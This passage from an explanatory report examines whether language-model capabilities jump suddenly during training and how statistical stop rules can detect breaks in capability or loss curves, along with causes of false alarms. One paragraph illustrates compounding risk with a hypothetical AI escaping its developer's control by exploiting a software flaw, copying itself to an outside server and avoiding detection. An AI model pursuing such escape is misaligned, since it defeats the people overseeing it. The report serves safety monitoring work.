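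The pattern extended to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two scoring methods accounted for over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had catalogued there. One gives credit only if the output exactly matches the right answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced "emergence" in small image networks by counting a reconstructed image as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff. The error itself declined smoothly as the networks grew.

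This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, but it does not show that every jump comes from scoring. The paper explicitly leaves open that language models may have real emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and the textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

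### When only complete success counts

A jump that comes from the scoring method can still reflect a real change in what a model can do. A program with one wrong character may not run, and an attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to enter a network is still outside it. In such cases the all-or-nothing score measures the result people care about, while the smoother score measures progress towards it.

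Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind concede this point in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), even though they think large jumps are rare. They add that researchers may not find the smooth measure that would have predicted an ability until after the ability has appeared. Some tasks have no obvious smooth measure, and their example is writing code that has to pass a set of tests.

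A developer can use both kinds of score. The token-level score gives a steadier curve for detecting a break, while the score on complete tasks shows whether the model has become useful or dangerous. If only the complete-task score bends, compounding is a likely explanation, but that alone doesn't make it safe to continue the run.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

If the scoring explanation is right, a smooth measure should remove the break. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a case where the break remained. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks.

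On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark and two sets of math problems), all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Their scores then climbed gradually, so the curve has a kink rather than a jump. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this team's data and tokenizer, but within the experiment the loss predicted scores well regardless of model size.

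Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two exam benchmarks with the probability the model gave the correct option, and the kink remained. They also tried the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts 25 percent on each scores 0.75, while a model that picks an option at random and is certain of it scores 1.5 on average. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less sure of its guesses, without learning anything. In the experiment, the Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but until then it was no better than that of a uniform guess. Some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues saw with this measure could also have come from models becoming less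 sure of their guesses.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the same conclusion with much smaller models, which had to resume a sequence they had seen earlier in their input. Larger models learned to do this after fewer training examples, but in one version of the test, models of every size learned it at a loss of about 0.065. In another version, the smallest model learned it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

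These results suggest that a developer could find the loss at which an ability appears in a small model and watch for that loss in a larger one. This would work only with the same data and tokenizer, and only for abilities the small model acquires. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models on no more than 500 billion tokens each. These stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks, so a developer could not have located the threshold from them.

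### Sudden learning inside a run

Some small networks learn far more abruptly. In "grokking", a network first memorises its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, and much later begins to get the new ones right. For example, it might memorise part of an addition table long before it learns the rule that fills in the rest. The training loss gives little sign of the change, because the network already gets the training examples right. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one explanation, that circuits that memorise compete with circuits that generalise.

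Grokking may be less common in pretraining, where models usually underfit their data instead of memorising it. Du and colleagues suggest that it could still happen on parts of the data. For instance, a model might have memorised the sums in its training text while still underfitting most of the text.

The best public evidence of jumps within language-model runs comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study used five sizes of Pythia, a set of open models with published checkpoints, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten runs that differed in their random seed, the number that determines the model's starting parameters. In one test, the model had to detect that a sequence was repeating and predict its next item.

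In a typical run, the model's probability for the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of the run, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7 percent of the 143,000 training steps. Probability is a smooth measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump. The timing varied with the seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, while some of the smaller models never learned it.

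In the same experiment, several attention heads had changed by the checkpoint where the ability appeared. Attention heads are components that select which earlier tokens a language model uses when predicting the next one. These heads had switched from attending almost evenly across the text to attending to the earlier copy of the sequence. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump was enough to recover most of the ability, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else the ability required.

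*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) offers weaker support. It reports simultaneous breaks in several smooth measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary. These breaks suggest that the model has reorganised internally, but not that it has gained a useful ability.

Even if abilities appear this suddenly, the overall loss falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a possible explanation from Eric Michaud and colleagues, who proposed that predicting language consists of a huge number of small, separate skills. If a model learns each skill abruptly but at a different time, the average loss over all of them declines smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues saw the individual steps in a toy problem with only sixteen rules to learn. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply when the model learned a rule.

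The Pythia tests used single prompts and very small models. They show that jumps can occur during a run, but not that a frontier model would gain a whole dangerous skill, such as planning a cyberattack, within 0.7 percent of its training.

### Identical recipes with different outcomes

Graphs of scores against model size usually show one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, ran hundreds. For one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size.

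At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size until most runs succeeded. Training only one model per size would probably have shown a sudden jump, while averaging all 200 runs would have shown a gentler climb. Both graphs would be accurate, because the first would show the results of single runs and the second would reflect how likely a run was to succeed at each size.

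The odds of success themselves began abruptly. No model with a single layer succeeded at any width, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A developer that trains only one small model could therefore miss an ability that the same recipe sometimes produces. If one run in ten gains the ability, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten runs will show it.

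Zhao and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10 percent, some still scored close to zero and the others scored 25 percent or more. When the questions made up more than 20 percent, all 80 copies scored at about the level of guessing (25 percent) or higher.

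The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU questions, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). But the distribution of overall training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, so it didn't show the split.

These copies differed mostly in whether they had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Guessing on MMLU earns 25 percent, so a score near zero means that the model isn't giving answers in the required form. Relearning this is a real change in behaviour and could trigger a stop rule based on MMLU, but it is a poor analogy for a sudden gain in dangerous knowledge.

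### OpenAI's account of loss and abilities

The experiments above involve small models or old benchmarks. For models near today's frontier, the main public account is Pachocki's post for OpenAI, which links levels of pretraining loss to the abilities the company saw at each level. The table's last column converts each loss into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token.

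| Loss on OpenAI's code | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | A later model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 47% |
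| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown, but expected to be transformative | About 50% |

The mathematics result sounds most like a jump. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that the results began once the company upgraded to the model at 0.76. The change looked abrupt because observers were comparing two finished models. The account includes no checkpoint scores, so the ability could have grown gradually during the newer model's training. A proof also fails if any essential step is wrong, so complete proofs could start to appear quite suddenly even if the reliability of each step improves slowly, as in the ten-token example.

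The table also doesn't show that a particular loss produces a particular ability. Pachocki assigned the abilities after seeing what the models could do, and says nobody could have known beforehand which would appear at which loss. As thezvi points out, loss and mathematical skill would be correlated anyway, because nearly everything about the models improves over time. thezvi adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart, another case of progress that came mostly after pretraining.

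The last row is different because it is a prediction. If models at 0.68 to 0.70 are only slightly better than those at 0.76, that will count against Pachocki's view. But he doesn't name an ability, so many kinds of impressive result would seem to confirm it. The prediction is a good reason for OpenAI to test widely as a run approaches 0.70, including for skills that its usual benchmarks leave out, but it is not evidence that a jump will happen there.

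### Google DeepMind's case against large jumps

Shah and colleagues base Google DeepMind's safety plans on an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that general abilities improve fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, for example if AI systems took over much of the research and supplied far more effort each month.

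The assumption allows for some surprises. It rules out a model going from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. Surprises must also be rare enough for a developer to deal with each one at reasonable expense, and confined to narrow skills, so that weaknesses elsewhere limit what the model can accomplish.

Part of the argument about jumps rests on the history of technology. When many people work on improving something, they divide the work into smaller problems, and after a breakthrough on one, the others usually still limit overall progress. Katja Grace and colleagues searched for exceptions and found several, including some that equalled more than a century of earlier progress. Grace still judged such a leap in AI fairly unlikely.

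The rest of the evidence comes from language models. In one study that the paper cites, researchers used models trained with a twentieth of the compute to predict a larger model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. In another, researchers predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 points. Shah and colleagues also searched the literature on emergence for cases in which a model went from chance to more than 90 percent on a task. They found only a few and describe two of them, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task called Hindsight Neglect. Each model used roughly ten times more compute than the one before it.

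This is good evidence that general ability rarely leaps between models of similar size, but it is less reassuring for larger steps. A model expected to score 40 percent could score 60 without exceeding the 20-point error, and that difference might matter. Tests within a run can be much closer together. Testing at intervals of 1.25 times the compute gives about ten tests over a tenfold increase, which might show that an apparent leap was a steady climb.

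Shah and colleagues acknowledge that no theory excludes a large jump, and that a radically different training method could produce one. They take threshold effects most seriously as a possible cause. For example, a model's reasoning might become coherent enough to make many new skills possible at once. But they expect such effects to be small, because thresholds are common in other technologies and discontinuous progress is rare.

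They also describe a jump that could happen after training, if someone outside the company discovered a new way of prompting a released model, or of connecting it to tools, that suddenly made it much more capable. No rule that monitors the training run could detect this.

If the assumption is right, a sudden leap in a broad index during a run is more likely to come from a fault in the test or a change in the training setup than from a real leap in general ability. The assumption matters less for the other half of Hillebrandt's trigger, because a run can overshoot the frontier without any break in its curve.

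### Smooth progress and sudden danger

Danger may rise unevenly even if every ability improves smoothly. Suppose an AI system could escape its developer's control only by doing four things in a row, such as finding a software flaw, exploiting it, copying itself to an outside server and avoiding detection. If its chance of success at each step rises over five tests from 50 percent to 60, 70, 80 and 90, its chance of completing all four rises from 6 percent to 13, 24, 41 and 66. The chance at each step rises by 10 points per test, but the gain in the combined chance grows from 7 points to 25.

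This calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. In practice, a weak target may make every step easier, which would let the system succeed more often at low skill and make the combined curve less steep. People can also respond between steps, for example by shutting down the server the system is using.

The change can be much more abrupt if one skill lags behind. Suppose the system succeeds 95 percent of the time at each of the first three steps but only 10 percent of the time at the last. It completes the sequence about 9 percent of the time. If its success rate at the last step then jumps to 80 percent, it completes the sequence about 69 percent of the time. An index that averaged fifty such skills would rise by only 1.4 points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

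This weakens the idea that narrow jumps are tolerable. Shah and colleagues reason that if one skill improves suddenly, other skills will probably hold the model back. Their argument holds while the model is weak at several of the steps, but it becomes less reliable as the model improves at them. A narrow jump that would have been harmless in an early model could therefore be dangerous in a later one.

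A developer can prepare for this by testing the steps separately. Scores on single steps rise well before a model can complete the whole sequence, and they show which weakness still prevents it from doing so. A stop rule could then halt the run when the weakest step starts to improve quickly, even if the broad index has barely changed. This works only for dangers the developer can break into steps in advance, so the rule could still miss an unforeseen combination of skills.

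## Testing a curve for a break

When a checkpoint scores higher than expected, the cause could be noise, a jump or the beginning of a kink. A stop rule has to tell these apart using only a few tests, because the run continues while it waits for more. The usual approach is to extend the old trend and measure how far the actual scores depart from it. Statisticians have several ways of doing this, and some need far more data than others.

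### Comparing a new score with the forecast

Suppose a model scores 40, 43, 46 and 49 at successive doublings of compute, and then 58 at the next. The developer knows from repeated testing that noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A line through the first four scores forecasts 52 for the fifth, so the new score is 6 points, or 4 standard deviations, above the forecast. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 30,000 tests.

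That calculation treats the line as exact. In fact the line comes from four noisy scores, and any error in its slope grows as the line extends past them. The correct yardstick is

standard error = σ √(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where σ is the noise in one score, n is the number of earlier tests, xᵢ are their positions on the horizontal axis, x̄ is the average position, and x* is the position of the new test. Here the positions are 1 to 4, their average is 2.5, and the new test is at 5. The sum under the root is 1 + 0.25 + 6.25/5 = 2.5, so the standard error is 2.37 points and the new score is about 2.5 standard errors above the forecast. Chance alone would produce a score that high about once in 175 tests.

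More baseline tests make the forecast more precise. If the alarm goes off at three standard errors, a score must be 7.1 points above the line to trigger it after four baseline tests, 5.7 after eight, and 5.0 after twenty.

The developer also has to estimate the noise from something other than these scores. In this example the first four scores happen to lie exactly on a line, so software that estimated the noise from their scatter would get zero and treat any deviation as infinitely significant. Even if the scatter had given an estimate of 1.5 points, an estimate from four scores is so unreliable that the chance of a false alarm at this level would be about 6 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

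This test needs only one score after the break, so it suits large jumps. Telling a jump from a kink takes a second score, which should be about 61 after a jump and 67 after a kink.

### Fitting two lines

To look for a kink, the software can fit a line that bends once:

score = a + b·x + c·max(0, x − τ)

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. This model forces the two pieces to meet at τ. Fitting two separate lines also allows for a jump there.

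Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested the two-piece fit on simulated histories of AI progress. Software chose the breakpoint, and an acceleration counted as detected once the slope ratio passed a cutoff. With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. In simulated histories with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate.

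The cutoff needs care. Suppose a steady curve rises 3 points per test with noise of 1.5, and the software fits separate lines to equal numbers of tests on either side of a breakpoint fixed in advance. The ratio will still differ from 1 by chance:

| Tests in each segment | Steady curve gives a ratio above 2 | Steady curve gives a ratio above 1.5 | True doubling gives a ratio above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
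| 3 | 10% | 22% | 78% |
| 4 | 2% | 11% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4% | 96% |
| 6 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

When the true ratio is 2, the estimated ratio exceeds a cutoff of 2 only half the time, however many tests there are, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true ratio as above it. A developer that wants to catch doublings should therefore set the cutoff below 2. Ho and colleagues got a ratio of 1.95 on real data, just below their cutoff of 2.

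The ratio of slopes also depends on where the breakpoint is placed. The noiseless scores 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 33, 38 and 43 bend at test 5. Fitting separate lines that meet at test 5 gives a ratio of 2.5, but a breakpoint at test 3 gives 1.9 and one at test 7 gives 1.75. With real noise, a misplaced breakpoint can make the ratio too high or too low, and Anthropic got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3 for one model by using three different breakpoints. Letting the software pick the breakpoint removes the temptation to choose a convenient one, but it also raises the false-alarm rate above the figures in the table, because the software picks the point where the noise looks most like a bend.

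Because a bent line has more freedom than a straight one, it always fits at least as well. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for that freedom:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n

Here n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the fitted line, and p is the number of quantities estimated in the fit. The straight line has two (a and b) and the bent line has four (a, b, c and τ). The test selects the fit with the lower BIC. With ten scores, it selects the bent line only if that line reduces RSS by at least 37 percent. With twenty, a 26 percent reduction is enough. Epoch AI used BIC this way to decide whether a history of scores needed a breakpoint.

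BIC fails on very short histories. In the earlier example, the bent line passes exactly through all five scores, so RSS is zero and the formula gives minus infinity. With the noise σ known to be 1.5, the developer can replace the first term with RSS/σ². The straight line then gets 9.6 and the bent line 6.4. That difference corresponds to odds of roughly five to one for a break, before allowing for how rare breaks are.

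A single breakpoint is also a simplification. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a companion post to the paper, notes that real accelerations might be more gradual and need other methods. A two-piece fit will often detect a gradual acceleration, but its breakpoint will not mark any particular event in the run.

### Adding up small deviations

A small lasting jump may never push any single score past three standard errors. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, catches it by adding up deviations over several tests:

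S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The sum, S_t, starts at zero, and z_t is the distance of score t above its forecast, in standard errors. The software subtracts a small allowance, k, each time, so that the sum tends to fall back to zero while the old trend holds. The software raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit, h. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures (Bourazas, 2026), gives δ/2 as the best choice of k for detecting a shift of δ standard errors.

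*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through a simulated case with a standard deviation of 5. After seven measurements, the average rises from 50 to about 56.5. None of the next eight measurements reaches 65, the three-standard-deviation limit for a single value. But with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the running sum goes 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98, 5.91, passing h and triggering the alarm at the fifth measurement after the change.

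A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Bourazas gives the limits below for k = 0.5, along with a formula for calculating the delays.

| Average tests between false alarms | Limit h | Average tests to detect a shift of one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 10.5 |

Raising h by one unit multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but adds only about two tests to the delay.

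A CUSUM has no advantage for large jumps. The textbook chapter compares a two-sided CUSUM with a rule that checks each value alone against limits of three standard deviations. The CUSUM takes 10 tests on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the single-value rule takes 44. For a shift of three standard deviations, the CUSUM takes 2.6 tests and the single-value rule takes 2.0. Engineers often run both.

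The running sum also helps the developer decide which checkpoints to examine after an alarm. The first test after S was last zero is an estimate of when the change began. When the process restarts, engineers sometimes set S to h/2 instead of zero, in case the problem remains. This head start cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 tests to 6.4, and shortens the time between false alarms only from 465 tests to 430.

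All these figures assume that the forecast is accurate, which is hard to achieve in a training run. If the software fits its line to only four tests and then keeps it fixed, there is about a one-in-six chance that the slope is too low by a standard error or more. With a slope one standard error too low, later scores on a steady curve would drift further above the line, and with h = 5 the alarm would sound on about the fourth new test. With twenty baseline tests, a slope one standard error too low would take about nineteen new tests to cause an alarm. A baseline from an earlier run with the same recipe would also help.

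Alternatively, the software can refit the line after every test and divide each new forecast error by its full standard error. That keeps the false-alarm rate correct on a steady curve, but the line soon shifts to fit a jump. The next table continues the earlier example with k = 0.5 and no further noise.

| Test | Score after a jump | z | S | Score after a kink | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
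| 5 | 58 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 58 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 61 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 67 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 64 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 76 | 3.5 | 7.9 |

With h = 5, the kink sets off the alarm at test 7 and the jump never does. By test 6, the refitted line has already absorbed most of the jump. A kink keeps producing scores above the forecast because the line always lags behind the new slope. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, documents free software that calculates CUSUM delays under steady drift, which is the pattern a kink produces when the old line stays fixed.

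Another assumption is that the noise in one test is independent of the noise in the next. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so a temporary wobble in the model may affect several scores in a row. Bourazas shows that if each deviation carries over half of the previous one, a CUSUM designed for one false alarm every 200 tests produces one every 38. The usual remedy is to model the carry-over on data from an ordinary period, subtract it, and run the test on what remains.

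### Searching for a jump anywhere on the curve

Hillebrandt's 2023 proposal cites a technique from a different field. In economics, a regression discontinuity is a sharp cutoff that changes how people are treated, such as a test score below which pupils get extra teaching. Researchers compare people just above and just below the cutoff to estimate what the treatment does. They used to find cutoffs by hand. Herlands, McFowland and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Local Regression Discontinuity Design Discovery*, automated the search. A stop rule has no use for the estimate of the treatment's effect, only for the search, which would work like this on a capability or loss curve:

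1. The software fits a smooth curve to all the data and records how far each point lies above or below it. The curve must not be flexible enough to follow a jump.
2. Around each point, it takes a neighbourhood of nearby points and splits them into left and right groups.
3. It compares two explanations of the deviations, one in which both groups have the same average and one in which the averages differ.
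4. It keeps the split that most favours a difference.

If the noise σ is the same throughout a neighbourhood, the score for a split is

LLR = n₀n₁ d² / (2σ²(n₀ + n₁))

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of points in the two groups and d is the difference between their average deviations. LLR stands for log likelihood ratio. With five points on each side, a difference of 3 points and noise of 1.5, it is 5, so the data are e⁵, or about 150, times as likely if the averages differ.

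A high score would be impressive for a single split chosen in advance. But the software has tried every neighbourhood and every split, and the best of many scores will be high even on a curve with no jump. Herlands and colleagues correct for this by randomization. They generate artificial datasets from the smooth curve plus random noise, run the whole search on each, and record its highest score. With 1,000 artificial datasets and a 5 percent significance level, the highest score from the real data must beat roughly the 50th-highest artificial score. This method doesn't require working out how many independent searches took place, because every artificial dataset goes through the same number. If a stop rule repeats the search after every checkpoint, the artificial runs must repeat it too, or the rule will produce too many false alarms.

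In simulations with 1,000 points on a single axis, the method located large jumps more accurately than five existing techniques. It also found cutoffs that economists already knew about. In data on emergency-room patients, it picked out the ages of 19 and about 23, when many young Americans lost coverage under their parents' insurance. It also flagged a break near age 17 that earlier studies had not identified.

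Most of these tests used far more data than benchmarks provide during a run. A neighbourhood in the simulations held 50 points, while the tightest testing schedule considered earlier has only 42 tests between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The method is better suited to the loss, which developers can measure thousands of times. It is also a poor choice for kinks, because a smooth curve drawn through a kink leaves deviations that slope up or down, and the search may wrongly report one of those slopes as a nearby jump.

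### How much data a jump or a kink needs

The table gives rough minimums when the noise is about half the normal gain between tests.

| Method | Best suited to | Tests before the break | Tests after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | A large jump | 8 | 1 |
| Two-piece fit | A kink | 5 | 5 |
| CUSUM | A small jump or a slow kink | 20, or an earlier run | 2 to 10 |
| Discontinuity search | A jump in the loss | Dozens | Dozens |

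Five tests can be a long wait. If the run's compute doubles between tests, it will have grown 32-fold by the fifth test after a kink. If tests come at every 25 percent increase in compute, it will have tripled.

Testing more often solves this problem for jumps but helps much less with kinks. After a jump, every new score is higher by the full amount, so ten tests in quick succession give ten measurements of the jump. After a kink, the gap from the old trend starts near zero and grows only as training continues. The error in a measured slope is roughly proportional to σ/(L√m), where σ is the noise in each score, L is the stretch of the axis that the tests cover, and m is the number of tests. Measuring the slope equally well over a tenth of the stretch therefore takes about a hundred times as many tests, or tests with a tenth of the noise. A developer cannot quickly confirm a modest kink with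 a benchmark of a few hundred questions, however often they run it, but might be able to with the loss, which is much less noisy.

### Replaying the test on earlier data

Before relying on any of these tests, a developer can check how it would have worked on past results. In a walk-forward check, the software fits the trend using only the results up to an early date, then applies the test. It then adds the next result and repeats, counting the alarms.

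Refitting a capability index changes its old scores, so hiding the later scores isn't enough to show how the curve looked at an earlier date. Anthropic therefore recalculated its whole index for each past release date, using only the data available at the time. It did this to check whether every new model looks like a trend break when it first appears. If so, another apparent break would mean little.

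Epoch AI used the same idea to compare eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured the curve's errors on later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. It mainly compared errors over the following six months. This check exposes curves that fit past data closely but forecast badly, which can happen when a curve has many adjustable parameters.

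For a rule that acts within a run, the equivalent is to replay the checkpoints of earlier runs. Suppose a developer replays five old runs with 40 tests each, and the rule never fires. Those 200 tests are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5 percent per test. At that rate, 47 percent of new runs with 42 tests each would have at least one false alarm. The check is weaker still if the developer adjusted the cutoff until the rule stopped firing on the old runs, so the developer should leave some runs out of that tuning.

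### How the choice of axis can bend a curve

Each of these methods assumes that normal progress is a straight line on the chosen axis. The log odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a common alternative to the raw percentage because they stretch out the ends of the scale. Switching between the two can create or remove a bend. In these examples, each slope ratio is calculated from one line fitted to the first three scores and another fitted to the last three.

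| Scores at five tests | Slope ratio, raw scores | Slope ratio, log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16% | 4.0 | 1.1 |

With a cutoff of 1.5, the first model would trigger a stop only on log odds and the second only on raw scores. The choice of scale also matters for time horizons. Horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours give a slope ratio of 4 in hours but 1 in logarithms. Epoch AI takes the logarithm before testing METR's data for a break.

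The curves in these examples bend gradually, without sharp corners. A smooth change of axis cannot create or remove a sharp corner, or turn a jump into steady progress. But five scores are rarely enough to tell a sharp bend from a gradual one, so the two-piece fit produces a kink either way. Conclusions about jumps therefore depend less on the choice of axis than conclusions about kinks do.

The choice of horizontal axis can produce a genuine corner in a curve if the relation between two measures of progress, such as time and compute, changes abruptly. If a developer doubles the number of chips halfway through a run, scores plotted against days may start to rise twice as fast, while the same scores plotted against compute show no change. Compute is therefore a better axis than time for a stop rule within a run.

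A capability index does not settle whether a curve really bends, because the index's units depend on the formula behind it. Abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 form a straight line. If someone replaced each ability θ with e^θ and adjusted the formula to match, the predicted answers to every question would stay the same, but the four abilities would become 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which curve steeply upward.

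A developer can choose the axis on which the curves from its earlier runs were straightest. This keeps false alarms down, but equal steps on that axis may not be equally dangerous. Requiring a break to appear on both raw scores and log odds would reduce false alarms further, but it would miss some real accelerations that appear on only one of the two scales.

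## False alarms and missed alarms

A statistical test can detect a break in a capability curve but cannot identify its cause. Developers change the training during long runs, chips fail, and benchmarks get new versions. Any of these can bend the curve without a dangerous gain in ability.

### Changes to the training

Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) measured a reduction close to 2.45 percent in every setting for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of predicting one token after another. If the same percentage applied to a model with a loss of 0.8 on OpenAI's code, the loss would fall by about 0.02, nearly as much as OpenAI's base models improved in a typical year between 2022 and early 2026.

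Developers often improve the data while lowering the learning rate, which makes it hard to identify why the loss fell. In the last tenth of its pretraining, the small European model in *MiniLingua* (2025) got a mixture with 30 percent high-quality data while its learning rate fell to zero. The paper attributes the sharp drop in loss to the data, but the falling learning rate probably contributed. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a Tamil-English model whose loss fell when its developers changed the learning rate, the data and the length of the training passages together, so the loss curve can't show how much each change contributed.

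A stop rule can allow for changes to the learning rate or training data if the developer announces them before the run, but developers sometimes make changes they hadn't planned. Marin, an open project that publishes detailed records of its training, lowered the learning rate of its 8-billion-parameter model after 3.78 trillion tokens, raised it at 4.78 trillion, and lowered it again at 11.1 trillion, changing the training data each time. The team had planned none of these phases, and decided on them as its deadlines and the available data changed. A stop rule could instead require engineers to register each change just before making it, and to test the model before and after. But if a real jump in capability came soon after a registered change, engineers could easily dismiss it as an effect of the change.

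Some of these bends reflect real learning. Marin ran the final phase of training for its 32-billion-parameter model twice, from the same checkpoint and with the same number of tokens. The second run used better-shuffled data, cleaner mathematics and extra Python code. According to Marin, the resulting model scored 42.7 percent on the programming benchmark HumanEval, against 29.3 for the first, while the average over 19 benchmarks rose only from 63.0 to 65.2. The better data improved the model's coding, but an alarm would still count as false here because a model at that level poses little danger.

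### Spikes, restarts and faulty hardware

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss, usually followed by a quick recovery. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had many in its first 70,000 steps, and by step 80,000 the team could no longer control them by limiting the size of each update. The team restarted from the step-80,000 checkpoint with extra normalisation in the model's attention layers. The loss rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens (some 300 steps), and then stopped spiking. Restarts that leave the model's design unchanged can cause little disruption. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that early in the run Marin used chips it could lose at short notice, and that recovery was almost automatic.

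A rule that stops a run only for unusual improvement would not be triggered by a spike in the loss, but could be triggered by the recovery. Suppose the loss at successive tests is 0.900, 0.896, 0.892 and 0.888, then 0.920 during a spike, then 0.880. The last drop is ten times the normal one. A line fitted to the first five values forecasts 0.909 for the sixth, so an ordinary score would appear to beat the forecast by 0.029. Without the spike, the line forecasts 0.880 exactly. Excluding tests taken during spikes therefore solves the problem with little downside, as long as the rule's definition of a spike is fixed before the run.

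Marin's run had one more break near step 190,000, in the first version of the final phase. The training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on held-out text did not change, so a rule based on held-out loss would not have triggered. The team concluded that its shuffling method had grouped similar documents together.

Faulty chips can also disturb a run without producing an error message, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that it can cause brief loss spikes or push the model's parameters permanently off course. But *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that on machines with real defects, the pretraining loss stayed close to normal while the parameters drifted. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found that permanent faults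 in graphics chips often leave the loss looking healthy but sometimes cause sharp spikes.

The size of a loss spike is a poor guide to how much lasting damage an error does to the model. In *TrainSDC* (2026), errors in the calculations that decide which earlier tokens the model attends to did more lasting harm, while errors elsewhere in the network caused larger but shorter changes in the loss. Since these errors mostly make a model worse, they are likely to cause false alarms mainly when the model recovers and its scores rise. They could also cause missed alarms by holding scores down while the model gains an ability.

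### Changes to the tests

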